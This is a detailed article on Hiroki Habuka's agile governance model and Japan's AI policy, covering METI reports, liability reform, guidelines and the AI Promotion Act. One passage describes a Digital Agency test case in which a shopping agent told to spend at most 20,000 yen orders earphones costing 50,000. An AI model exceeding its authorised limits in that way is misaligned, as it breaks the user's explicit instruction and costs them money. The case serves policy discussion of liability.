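# Hiroki Habuka on Japan's agile governance approach to AI regulation

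## Habuka's career and the question he works on

Hiroki Habuka is a Japanese lawyer and former civil servant who helped develop "agile governance", the model behind much of Japan's AI policy. Under this model, government, companies and citizens agree on shared goals, then keep checking and revising both the rules and the goals. Throughout his work, Habuka asks who should manage the risks of a technology that changes faster than legislators can rewrite the law. He argues that the companies that build and use the technology should manage its risks first, on their own initiative and in dialogue with the people it affects. Government should support them with up-to-date guidance, collect and share what they learn about good practice and serious incidents, and keep enforcing existing laws.

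He gave a short version of this in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), a public conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. He said that all countries want to speed up the use of AI, and that all find regulation lagging behind both the speed of technology and the diversity of social values. He acknowledged that he was simplifying when he said that the United States leaves the market to fill this gap, the European Union writes rules, and Japan lets companies take the initiative while the government backs them with non-binding guidance.

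In KPMG's *いま企業に求められているAIガバナンスとは* (2024), an interview about what AI governance now demands of companies, Habuka described three difficulties that even a faster parliament would face. First, AI systems are opaque and can produce different outputs from the same input, so nobody is sure how to measure their safety. Second, people don't share a definition of fairness or privacy. Third, values often conflict. A developer who strips all personal information out of the training data may end up with a less accurate system, and one who discloses too much about a system may help those who want to misuse it. Habuka concluded that neither statutes nor guidelines can settle the details in advance, and that the people running each system have to improve it step by step, in consultation with the people it affects.

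More recently, Habuka (2025) wrote in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* that governments had come to treat AI as a matter of national security and economic competitiveness as well as product safety. This poses a problem for his approach, because a company can test its own product but is badly placed to judge a threat to the state.

### Career

Habuka earned a bachelor's degree and a juris doctor in law at the University of Tokyo. He then studied at Stanford Law School as a Fulbright fellow, for a master's degree in international economic law, business and policy, and he is licensed to practise in Japan and New York State. Before his best-known government job, according to CSIS, he worked at the World Trade Organization, the Japanese law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, Japan's Financial Services Agency and the Paris office of the American firm McDermott Will & Emery. He says he turned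 to policy and joined the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) because of the pace of digital technology he saw as a student on the American West Coast.

At METI, Habuka was deputy director for global digital governance and worked on AI, privacy, data security and the regulation of digital platforms. According to a biography from those years on an OECD website, he was in charge of "establishing a new regulatory framework for digitalized society". He was also a visiting lecturer at the University of Tokyo's school of public policy.

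His main work there was the Governance Innovation series, the reports that define agile governance. METI's Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0 published the first report in 2020 and the second in 2021 (METI, 2022). Habuka was a lead author, but the group had more than 30 members by late 2021, including law professors, economists, engineers, practising lawyers and company executives. The reports show what the group was willing to endorse, so Habuka's own opinions are safer to take from what he has published or said under his own name.

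The study group's minutes indicate that Habuka left the ministry between September 2021 and December 2022. METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第14回 議事録* (2021), the record of a meeting on 1 September 2021, lists him among the officials as international coordinator for governance strategy. He told the members at that meeting that the English draft of the second report had drawn about 11,000 visits in two weeks, and that the project had brought about 30 invitations to speak. METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第18回 議事録* (2022), the record of a meeting on 28 December 2022, lists him as a committee member, a professor at Kyoto University's law school and chief executive of a company named Smart Governance. Another official had his old post by then.

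Habuka continued to work on the ministry's projects. At the December 2022 meeting he presented a draft of *Governance Principles for a Digitalized Society*, which he had written with the World Economic Forum. METI hoped to bring it to the G7 during Japan's presidency in 2023. An official said that a bottom-up proposal from the private side would have more legitimacy than one from government alone, and that experts from the G7 countries would discuss the text. The proposal was less bottom-up than the official suggested, because Habuka had recently coordinated the same policy inside the ministry.

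The World Economic Forum had already honoured Habuka in 2020, when its Global Future Council on Agile Governance and Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, named him one of the world's 50 most influential people revolutionising government, the "Agile 50". The listing, which appears on his Forum profile page, *Hiroki Habuka*, is a real mark of standing, though among people who already favoured agile governance. Habuka's division at METI had close ties to the Forum. Chizuru Suga, who headed the division in September 2021, had run the Forum's Japan centre until that June and had promoted agile governance from there.

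### Four roles at once

Habuka is now a research professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Law, a non-resident fellow at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center and chief executive of Smart Governance Inc. He is also representative director of the AI Governance Association, which CSIS describes as the largest Japanese association devoted to AI governance. In March 2025, when he had just taken up the post, the association had nearly 100 member companies, most of them Japanese and the rest from the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. Its members share good practice and draft policy recommendations. According to the World Economic Forum, Habuka also advises the government as an expert and consults for leading companies on digital governance.

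So he writes as scholar, government adviser, consultant and industry representative at once. A reader should know this whenever he argues for voluntary action by companies. The members of his association are among the businesses that binding rules would burden, and helping companies to govern themselves is part of how he earns his living. (The second interest is the weaker one. Strict laws make plenty of work for consultants too.)

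The association also contributes to the guidance itself. Japan's main voluntary guidance on AI risk is the AI Guidelines for Business. In the year to March 2026, the communications ministry did its main work on the text in an expert panel, according to a ministry briefing, 総務省's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026). An executive director of Habuka's association sits on the panel, according to the August 2026 member list, 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026). Other members include academics, lawyers, and people from Google, Amazon Web Services, SoftBank, Fujitsu and a consumer federation. Habuka would call this an example of the model, because it depends on companies' knowledge. It also means that some of the companies the guidelines address help to write them.

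None of this makes his arguments wrong, and each can be checked separately. He made two of them in the KPMG interview, where his questioners came from firms that sell AI governance services of their own. He said that Volvo, a carmaker and not a government, developed the seat belt, and that governments recommend such practices and sometimes write them into regulation. The example supports the claim that companies often find the safety measure first, but it is much weaker evidence on whether everyone would have adopted seat belts without a law. He also cited research on aircraft accidents, without naming a study, which found that punishing violations does little, while reporting incidents fully, sharing good practice and praising those who do well cut accidents dramatically. But airlines fly under licences that a regulator can withdraw, so the research is evidence about how to enforce rules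 and only weak evidence about whether to have them.

In the same interview, however, he said that delaying regulation risks letting AI run unchecked. He also warned of a future in which a few AI developers and providers make enormous profits while many people lose their jobs and fall into hardship.

### Soft law, hard law and Society 5.0

Throughout his writing, Habuka distinguishes hard law, which is binding and backed by sanctions, from soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. Soft law can still have legal effects. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to comply with the law. Habuka told CSIS that most soft law documents in Japan are reference material so far, though a company that follows them may face less risk in a civil lawsuit.

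Agile governance uses both hard law and soft law. At the September 2021 meeting, one member of the METI study group complained that some readers had taken the second report to allow only one of them. Another member supported soft law but warned against issuing guidelines indiscriminately, and wanted hard law to provide certification schemes and penalties that would give companies a reason to take part.

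The other pair is general AI law and sector-specific regulation. A general AI law, such as the EU's, covers AI across the economy. Sector-specific regulation leaves AI to the laws of each field, so road traffic law governs a driverless car, financial law governs an algorithm that scores borrowers, and the privacy regulator acts on a breach of privacy whether or not AI was involved. Habuka defends the sector-specific approach, arguing that AI works by statistics and probability and so tends to amplify old risks more than it creates new ones.

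That reasoning is weakest for powerful models that belong to no particular sector. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), a news report that draws on official papers, a member of a government working group objected in October 2026 that sector laws apply close to the point of use, and that nothing comparable covers the stage at which developers build and experiment with a model.

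"Society 5.0", the phrase in the study group's name, is the Japanese government's term for the society it wants. The government introduced it in 2016, counting hunting, farming, industrial and information societies as the first four. The fifth would be centred on people and would join cyberspace and physical space closely enough to raise growth and solve social problems. Habuka links the programme to Japan's ageing population and shortage of workers, which make AI look like a necessity. He also gives a cultural reason, which is much harder to test: Japanese people are at ease with robots, and this may go back to animist belief. Japanese policy therefore put promoting AI first, and governance developed as a way to make that promotion safe.

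### Who does what in the Japanese government

Four government bodies matter most in Japan's AI policy. METI promotes AI in business and oversees the Japan AI Safety Institute, which publishes methods for evaluating AI safety. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications handles ethical and social questions and represents Japan in the OECD and the G7, including the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The Cabinet Office coordinates national strategy. The Digital Agency puts government services online and removes rules that depend on paper or a human presence. METI and the communications ministry jointly issue the AI Guidelines for Business, while regulators for finance, privacy and other fields enforce their own laws.

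The Cabinet Office's role has grown the most since March 2025, when Habuka outlined this arrangement for CSIS and noted that the office had never had a clear mandate to coordinate AI policy. That May, parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which set up a headquarters under the prime minister. The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, according to the draft of a successor plan (Cabinet Office, 2026). *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) followed in July 2026.

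Habuka said in 2025 that the Digital Agency had repealed all the "analog" rules, which demand paper documents, full-time staff on site or inspection by eye. The agency's own figure is slightly lower, at about 99% of the national revisions it thought necessary, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the agency hosted a new expert panel on how much AI may do of the work that the law reserves for qualified people, and who is responsible for what an AI agent does. In one of its test cases, a shopping agent told to buy earphones for no more than 20,000 yen orders a pair for 50,000.

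The Cabinet Office working group has begun to consider hard law. A draft of 11 November 2026 would place safety duties on companies that offer AI above a certain level of performance, with penalties for those that disobey an order. 日本時事新聞 reports that Habuka is not among the group's seven members. The chair is George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. He was vice-chair of METI's agile governance study group and also sits on the Digital Agency's panel.

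### Main writings

Habuka writes for foreign readers mostly through CSIS and for Japanese readers in books and law journals. Mori Hamada & Matsumoto lists several of his Japanese articles besides the works below, including a three-part column of advice on AI governance and a piece on agile governance for self-driving systems.

- 2020: *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0* (METI study group; Habuka as a lead author)
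- July 2021: *Governance Innovation Ver. 2: A Guide to Designing and Implementing Agile Governance* (METI study group)
- September 2021: "Outline of Agile Governance", in the law journal *NBL* (in Japanese)
- August 2022: *Agile Governance Update*, the third report in the series, in its version 3.1 (METI study group)
- February 2023: *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency* (CSIS)
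- June 2023: *The Path to Trustworthy AI* (CSIS)
- May 2024: *Shaping Global AI Governance*, with David U. Socol de la Osa (CSIS)
- By October 2024: *AIガバナンス入門* (*Introduction to AI Governance: From Risk Management to Social Design*), a book in Japanese from the publisher Hayakawa
- February 2025: *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (CSIS)
- October 2025: *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (CSIS)

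## How agile governance is meant to work

METI's study group developed agile governance over four reports, and the model became stricter over time. The group began by arguing that ministries can't write rules fast enough. By the fourth report, it was discussing strict liability and criminal sanctions for companies that fail to govern themselves.

### What each report added

For the first report, in July 2020, METI (2020) invited up-and-coming researchers and practitioners in law, finance, technology and business to rethink governance for a digital economy. They examined rule-making, compliance, monitoring and enforcement, and the roles of government, companies and citizens in each, according to METI's Japanese draft of the next report. The group had three aims: rules should not block useful technology, somebody should control its risks, and regulators should use the new tools themselves.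 METI (2021) called these governance for, of and by innovation.

The second report, from July 2021, made the case for agile governance itself, according to METI's summary of the series, *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022). Readers then wanted to know how to run it in practice, so the group wrote a third report with processes and examples, according to METI's *Report "Agile Governance Update" Compiled* (2022). The fourth, METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), came out in September and covers how regulation, criminal sanctions and civil liability might change to give companies a reason to take part.

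Habuka was a lead author of the earlier reports, but the 2025 report lists him only as a member, as of February 2023. Its passages on criminal law cite another member, Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University. The 2025 proposals are therefore the group's, and much of the text records members' views without adopting them. Habuka did support the general direction early on. In February 2021, he presented the draft second report to the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body. According to JDLA's *Study Group 'AI governance and its Evaluation' Report on the Session #9* (2021), he wanted corporate sanctions that focus on managing risk and improving systems.

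### Why regulation, markets and citizens each fall short

In its 2022 report, METI defined governance broadly, as all the technical, organisational and social systems that the people concerned design and run to keep risks acceptable while maximising the benefits of innovation. This includes statutes, encryption schemes, companies' terms of use and complaints offices.

The group found five weaknesses in regulation. Detailed duties go out of date, and nobody can set uniform measures for monitoring. When several systems interact, or a machine operates autonomously, it is hard to say who caused an accident. Online services cross national borders and the boundaries between ministries. For example, an app that combines trains, taxis and payments needs rules on transport, radio, payments and privacy. A knowledge gap underlies these problems, as companies now know far more about the technology than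 officials do.

Customers can discipline a company through the market only if they can judge what they buy and switch to another provider. Users can rarely see how a service processes their data, and a dominant platform may leave them no alternative. Citizens can vote, comment on draft rules or complain online, but the group thought these had too little effect on administration. It also worried that people form their views from one-sided or false information.

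The group concluded that all three should work together, with business in the central role. Companies would move from following rules to making them, and government would move from setting rules to bringing people together and creating incentives. Habuka made the same basic point in *Governance for Society 5.0*, a Governance Matters interview from his METI years, saying that Japan needed innovation in governance as well as in technology.

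The knowledge gap is a good reason to involve companies but a weaker reason to trust them, since those who know most about a risk also have the most to hide. In one of the group's own examples, Facebook's research found that 13.5% of teenage girls using Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide worse, and the public learned of this from a former employee.

### The cycle, step by step

Every participant, whether a ministry, a company or a city, is supposed to run its own cycle and coordinate with the others. METI describes six steps but adds that in practice people will go back and forth between them.

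1. Set goals. The participant lists everyone with a stake, works out the good and bad effects on each, and decides how to balance them. For a data business, that could mean data providers, hardware makers, users, regulators and insurers.
2. Design the overall system, which METI calls "governance of governance". This is a division of labour. Regulation might fix the level of safety, companies choose how to reach it, and customers and citizens keep judging the results. Where an accident would be catastrophic, as at a nuclear plant, the state may still write detailed rules.
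3. Design the particular parts: the technology, the rules (from company bylaws to statutes) and the organisations. Staff must be able to raise problems without fear of retaliation.
4. Operate the system. The participant monitors it, with real-time data where possible, tells others how it is working, and gives people who suffer harm a way to complain, use mediation or go to court.
5. Evaluate the results against the goals, together with outsiders. An insurer or a certifying body could collect reports of accidents and near-misses in one place, so that everybody learns from them.
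6. Re-examine the risks and the goals themselves, at regular intervals or when something changes.

Two loops connect these steps. In the inner loop, the participant finds that the system is missing its goals, redesigns it and tries again. This is the plan-do-check-act cycle familiar to managers. In the outer loop, the participant watches conditions outside the system and changes the goals when they no longer fit those conditions. New technology, public expectations or laws could each prompt such a change.

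The group expected constitutional values to change slowly, through wide deliberation, while the people involved in a particular drone service might revise its safety targets often.

At the September 2021 meeting, according to METI, a member traced the double loop to an association that works on the dependability of open computer systems. The same member pointed out that the outer loop works only if somebody notices that conditions have changed. Designers often know beforehand which events would force a redesign, so they should write these down and watch for them. Another member, who works on security in cars and aircraft, feared that engineers and the public would struggle to keep up with constant revision.

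Japan already has one law that resembles the cycle. The act, which took effect in 2021, requires large digital platforms to disclose their trading terms and assess themselves every year or so. The economy minister reviews each assessment with input from business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. The minister first did this in December 2022.

### A gas plant in both loops

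Under Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act, a plant must normally stop once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017 a plant can qualify as "super-certified" if it uses technology such as networked sensors and real-time data, and has an advanced system for managing risk. It may then run for up to eight years without stopping, and inspections take place while it operates.

METI gives this as an example of governing with the help of new technology. It doesn't apply the two loops to the plant, so the events below are hypothetical.

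The goal is to keep the risk of a leak or explosion acceptably low. Suppose that after two years the operator finds several small leaks that the sensors caught late. The plant is not meeting its goal, so the operator moves the sensors, adds more, or checks the weak pipes by hand. These changes are part of the inner loop because the goal stays the same.

Suppose that the sensors work perfectly, but criminals have begun to break into networked industrial equipment. An evaluation against the old goals would reveal nothing wrong, because nobody had set a goal for resisting intruders. In the outer loop, someone has to notice this change outside the plant, and the operator and the regulator then add the new goal and design for it.

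The 2017 reform was an example of the government's inner loop at work. Officials kept the goal of safety but replaced a method that better monitoring had made wasteful.

The rule on plant shutdowns is a good example of flexible regulation, but it works because the law is binding. An operator that meets the state's conditions can run its plant for years without stopping, while one that doesn't must still stop every year. A company that ignores a voluntary guideline faces no comparable consequence.

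### Giving companies a reason to take part

In his JDLA talk, Habuka emphasised that companies should "comply and explain", meaning that they state their own commitments and show the public how they keep them. Japan's Corporate Governance Code had asked them to "comply or explain", and many avoided explaining. METI cites a 2018 survey in which half of the responding companies preferred to comply as far as possible rather than explain. Another 28% admitted that they complied only formally and had not yet put some measures into practice.

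Disclosure can become a formality, and customers don't always demand better. In early 2021, before generative AI made the risks familiar, participants in the JDLA session said that companies buying AI were not asking for risk assessments, and that sellers had failed to explain why the assessments mattered.

Certification lets companies benefit commercially from good conduct. Japan's Sharing Economy Association, for example, has third parties assess the safety of its members' services and publishes the results. Government can also offer rewards. According to METI, the National Tax Agency may wait longer before re-auditing a company whose internal tax governance it judges to be good.

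Penalties are still necessary for those who cheat. At the JDLA session, participants noted that someone at the centre of a company could cover up wrongdoing. They wanted sanctions under which a company risks less by disclosing a problem than by hiding it. The 2025 report is largely an attempt to design such a system.

### The 2025 proposal on regulation, sanctions and liability

The group argued that existing law rests on the assumption that someone can say in advance what the right conduct is. METI uses driver-assistance systems as an example of where this assumption fails. Drivers are legally expected to step in when the system goes wrong, and those who fail to do so may face a damages claim or prosecution. But research in cognitive science suggests that people pay less attention when a machine does most of the work, and that even trained staff, such as airport baggage screeners, miss very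 rare events. Punishing the driver may therefore do little to improve safety.

Holding the manufacturer responsible doesn't help much either. Regulators can't write a precise rule while engineers still disagree about what a safe interface looks like, and a manufacturer that had to bear every loss might give up on the product. Some members added that the law can discourage honesty, because a company's best strategy is to keep quiet if disclosure only makes its legal position worse.

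The proposed reform has four main parts.

The first is strict civil liability. A company that develops or supplies a system would pay for the harm the system causes, whether or not the company was careless. Under ordinary negligence law, a court decides which precautions the company should have taken, and courts are poorly placed to judge complex technology. Strict liability leaves that decision to the company. If a precaution costs 10 million yen and would prevent 30 million yen of expected harm, a company liable for that harm will take the precaution without being told. If the precaution costs 50 million yen, the company will pay compensation instead and add the cost to its price. Its liability also grows with its sales, whereas under negligence law a company that has met the standard of care owes nothing, however much it sells.

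The company would be exempt from paying for harm from a risk that nobody had recognised, provided it can prove that it had searched for risks properly. It would still pay for harm from known risks, including those that nobody yet knows how to treat. Following a certifier's criteria or an industry standard in good faith would count as proof. A court would then examine only the search and leave the choice of precautions to the company.

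The second part is insurance. Insurers would set premiums by how well each company manages its risks, perhaps using live data from its systems. Unrecognised risks are hard to insure because there are no statistics on them, so victims would claim from a collective fund. The state might reinsure that fund, as it does with earthquake insurance, or compensate victims directly.

The third part is meant to stop companies from exploiting the exemption by pretending they didn't know about a problem. Some members proposed deferred prosecution agreements, which American prosecutors use in corporate cases. The company admits the facts, helps the investigation, compensates victims, pays a penalty and reforms its organisation. In return, the prosecutor delays prosecution. If the company breaks the agreement, the prosecutor can go ahead with the case and already has the company's admission. In its 2022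 report, METI had outlined an early version in which a company that refused to cooperate after an accident could face heavy fines and lose its certification.

The fourth part is regulation that can keep up with software. Approving a fixed product works poorly for a system that its maker updates every few weeks. Regulators could instead set the performance they want and certify the company by checking whether it can find and correct its own mistakes. METI points to an American trial of this approach with makers of medical software.

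These parts depend on one another, which explains why the group wanted to reform them together. The exemption is safe only if companies run a serious risk by lying, and they will be candid only if it helps them. The reform would require major legal changes. One view in the group was that deferred prosecution would require severe criminal liability for everyone connected with an accident, because companies would otherwise have no reason to bargain. Japan would also need lawyer-client privilege, stronger protection for whistleblowers and published guidelines for prosecutors. METI acknowledges that many people see good reason to keep the current system, and presents the whole reform as one possible direction.

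The economic argument also has a weak point. METI itself says that strict liability leads to the right level of safety only if companies compete, yet in the 2022 report the group complained that dominant platforms leave customers without a choice. A dominant company could therefore pass the cost of accidents on to its customers. The result would also depend on who writes the standards for a proper search. If industry sets them low, companies will easily qualify for the exemption and the public fund will pay.

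### The model abroad

The ideas spread through a small international network in which Habuka and his colleagues were active. The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Agile Governance published a toolkit for regulators in 2020 and helped found Agile Nations, a group of governments that cooperate on rules for innovation. Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom set it up in November 2020, and their ministers first met in October 2021, according to METI. Habuka told the study group about Agile Nations in September 2021 and hoped to produce work that Japan could present there.

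METI also hoped to bring to the G7 the principles that Habuka had drafted with the Forum. In April 2023 the G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki and agreed that emerging technologies need governance that is agile, distributed and multistakeholder. According to METI, they drew on recommendations from a task force of experts and industry representatives from the G7 countries. It is unclear how much of Habuka's draft went into those recommendations. The ministers also named the rule of law, due process, democracy and human rights as values to protect. The agreement gave the model diplomatic standing but didn't oblige any country to change its laws.

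### Guidelines that nobody can enforce

At the September 2021 meeting, Chizuru Suga, the head of Habuka's division at METI, warned that agile governance could easily lead to the mass production of unenforceable guidelines. She asked the group to connect the model to regulatory reform, auditing and corporate governance. According to METI, members shared her concern. One feared "agile governance wash", in which companies advertise the model but do nothing, as some do with green claims. Another speaker warned that if the group did only what was easy, it would end up with nothing but guidelines.

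In 2022 the group gave a partial response, recommending more guidelines but also outlining the new sanctions. METI had meanwhile commissioned a survey of about eight practical cases to analyse the model's problems. The 2025 report gives the full response, which is serious on paper because a company that ignored its duties could lose money, lose its certification or face prosecution.

But it took four years, and the result was another report. In 2021, one member had suggested that METI should eventually sponsor a law to promote governance reform, and Suga replied that she wouldn't hesitate if the group reached that conclusion. The 2025 report contains no bill or timetable. Until parliament acts on something like it, Suga's objection still applies to any guideline that no existing law supports.

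### Who answers for failures, and who gets a say

Hiroshi Nakagawa, an AI researcher and member of the group, judged in May 2021 that agile governance is more flexible and closer to reality than governance by fixed rules, because it lets people revise even the goals behind the rules. That flexibility also makes it harder to hold anyone to account, because a company that misses its target can say conditions have changed and choose another. As a safeguard, the group wants participants to publish their goals and the criteria for judging them, and to involve others in any revision, but this works only if outsiders have the time and knowledge to check.

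Close monitoring also complicates consent. One member, apparently the Keio University law professor Takehiro Ohya, noted in September 2021 that agile governance needs detailed data on what happens to people. Japanese practice has mostly been to tell people what their data will be used for and ask for their consent. Under agile governance the purpose may change later, so people would have to agree to uses that nobody can yet describe.

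A member complained at the same meeting that communities had been prominent in the group's first round of work but had faded from view in the second. The group's membership had the same gap, as nobody on the January 2022 list in METI's report represents a consumer organisation or a trade union. A specialist in consumer law wanted independent committees to stand between government and industry when they write rules together.

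In the 2025 report, METI concedes that it is hard to decide who counts as a stakeholder, and that the model's democratic legitimacy depends on that decision. It would let each company or agency make an initial choice of stakeholders and move quickly. People wrongly left out could then go to court to claim a place in the process. Few voluntary schemes offer such a right, but people can use it only after the system is running, and the burden falls on those with the least information. The group warned that the cost of going to court can make people give up.

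## Guidelines, existing laws and the AI Promotion Act in Japan

In *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency* (2023), Habuka divided Japan's AI rules into "regulation on AI", which manages the risks of AI, and "regulation for AI", which reforms laws that hinder its use. He counted guidelines and standards as regulation too. Regulation on AI was then mostly voluntary, because METI thought that binding rules for all AI systems were unnecessary for the moment. Regulation for AI meant changing binding law, which the government was much more willing to do.

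### Making room for AI in old laws

Some of these reforms apply to a single field. Since 2020, Japan has allowed cars that can drive themselves under certain conditions to use public roads. Certified credit companies can now use data and AI to decide how much a customer may borrow. They previously had to apply a statutory formula based on income and family structure.

The broadest reform dealt with "analog" rules, which assumed that a person would do the work. A government commission called Digital Rincho began addressing them in November 2021 and initially listed about 5,000. According to Habuka, by the end of May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 laws, regulations and official circulars it had targeted by then, or about 98%.

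He also pointed out that the revised rules let a company use AI in place of an inspector but don't specify which systems are good enough, or who is liable if a faulty system causes a violation. For example, a bridge operator that switches to drones and image recognition can't know beforehand whether the regulator will accept the software, and if the software misses a crack, it is unclear who is liable. Habuka expects companies to hold back from using AI this way until the government specifies how much risk each law allows and there is an agreed way to test AI systems against that level.

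The government now plans to widen the review to more than 16,000 laws and rules to make way for AI, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*. Its Regulatory Reform Promotion Council has also begun reviewing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* (2026).

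Parliament made a similar reform to copyright law in 2018, amending the Copyright Act with effect from January 2019. (Habuka's texts variously date the change to 2016, 2017 and 2018.) A developer may copy works without permission to train a model if the purpose is not for people to enjoy the works themselves and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright holder. At CSIS, Habuka agreed that a company could probably train a model on Disney films to learn the principles of animation. Using only Mickey Mouse material to produce a similar character, however, could infringe copyright.

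In 2025 he welcomed a similar proposal for personal data. Companies could share the data without consent if they used it only for statistics, a category that includes AI development. He added that someone would have to make sure they didn't use it for anything else.

### What the guidelines ask, and why companies follow them

The AI Guidelines for Business cover companies that develop AI, build it into products and services, or use it in their work. They set out ten common principles: human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. In practice, companies should manage risks, keep technical documents, control quality and give others the information they need about a system.

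Habuka notes that the EU requires much the same of high-risk systems. But European authorities can act when a company skips a required process, while in Japan enforcement depends on whether a harmful outcome has occurred.

The guidelines are due for an update in March 2027. On 30 October 2026 the communications ministry's expert panel began discussing AI agents and robots, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The proposals include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and stopping it when something goes wrong.

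Contracts can turn voluntary guidance into an obligation. METI has published a checklist that helps the developers and users of an AI system decide who bears which risks, and whatever they write into the contract binds them. Guidance can also matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. The company can cite official guidance it followed in its defence, and a victim could cite guidance it ignored as evidence against it.

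Habuka thinks culture matters as well. Japanese businesses dislike going to court and prefer to agree on things beforehand, so they want a framework that everybody accepts. Public opinion can also stop a lawful project. In 2023 he noted that companies had abandoned some AI projects because of criticism, mainly over privacy, and not necessarily because they had broken any rule.

### A safety institute that promotes adoption

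At CSIS, Habuka described the Japan AI Safety Institute as a promoter of AI, not a regulator, since it was established under METI. He argued that business leaders hesitate to use a technology whose inner workings they can't see, and that they will adopt it sooner if the institute gives them a reliable way to test it.

Government minutes from November 2025 indicate that the institute is legally part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI. So Habuka is right about the ministry, but the institute also serves the rest of the government. In *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a policy briefing, the Cabinet Office lists 13 government bodies as the institute's partners, including the police and the defence ministry, and describes the institute as a neutral third party.

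Its work so far fits Habuka's description fairly well. Since opening in February 2024, it has published guides to evaluating AI and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also leads joint testing with foreign institutes and is building a benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI in Japan. The government plans to roughly double the institute's staff, using the British institute as a model.

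A government working group now wants to expand the institute's role by law. If the institute starts judging models for officials who can issue orders, companies may be less likely to see it as a helper.

### The proposals of 2024 and the retreat from them

In early 2024, Japan seemed about to regulate the largest AI models. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a concept paper in February, and the government's AI Strategy Team followed in May with *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), which has sections on when to use hard law and how to treat developers of high-risk AI. According to Habuka, both papers recommended new rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on.

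The AI Policy Study Group, an expert committee under the Cabinet Office, dropped the idea in its interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February. It wanted to use existing laws first and add legal rules only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. It also questioned whether size was the right test, since some highly capable models were no longer especially large. But it proposed a law to strengthen central coordination and let the government ask companies for information.

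Habuka gave three reasons for the change. First, the risks of AI are complex, and it is still hard to assess the safety of advanced models. Second, the international mood had shifted, as President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI and Europeans worried about overregulation. Third, the ruling party had lost its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious laws harder to pass.

Only the first reason is about AI itself, and it could equally support requiring developers to give the government information. The other two are about politics, so they could stop applying after an election or a serious incident.

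At CSIS in March 2025, Habuka called the 2024 proposals an exception to a policy that had barely changed since 2016. What he wrote at the time suggests less continuity. In May 2024 he saw momentum towards binding law, and in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025) he called the interim report a "marked departure from earlier proposals". By November 2026, the government was again drafting binding rules for advanced models.

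In the same 2025 paper, Habuka criticised the study group's discussions as closed and non-transparent, and asked for a process that drew on more fields. The group was partly open, since it held hearings with 15 researchers, companies and others, took public comments, and had a member from an association of consumer advisers. The government also published a summary of the group's last meeting, 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

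But others have since made similar complaints. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, objected that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft of the second AI Basic Plan.

Habuka also advised the government to look for good practice when it collects information from companies, to avoid criticising them for what it learns, and to limit who sees sensitive material. He feared that companies that cooperated would be criticised for what they disclosed, while those that refused would face no scrutiny.

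### The AI Promotion Act as a cycle

The AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. Habuka reads it as a plan-do-check-act cycle for the whole country, much like the inner loop of agile governance.

- Plan: the prime minister's AI headquarters draws up an AI Basic Plan for the cabinet to adopt.
- Do: the government supports research, data centres and training, issues guidelines and uses AI itself. Companies are expected to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, research institutions to develop people and spread their results, and citizens to take an interest.
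- Check: the government gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and considers what to do about them.
- Act: it can revise laws, guidelines and the plan in response, and give companies guidance and advice.

Under the AI Promotion Act, businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, according to the Cabinet Office's summary. This is a legal duty, although companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Habuka describes the duties on companies as non-binding, which slightly understates this one.

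### What the government has done with the Act

The planning has gone quickly, and on 19 December 2025 the headquarters adopted the guidelines required by the Act. Under the guidelines, everyone involved with AI should match precautions to risks, involve the people affected, manage AI from development through to use, and adapt quickly. They are voluntary, like the AI Guidelines for Business.

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan a few days later, and the government began revising it after about six months. Officials were responding to rapid progress in AI and the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026). In the second plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, the cabinet made Habuka's term official policy, promising "responsible agile governance" and constant review of the rules, including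 the Act.

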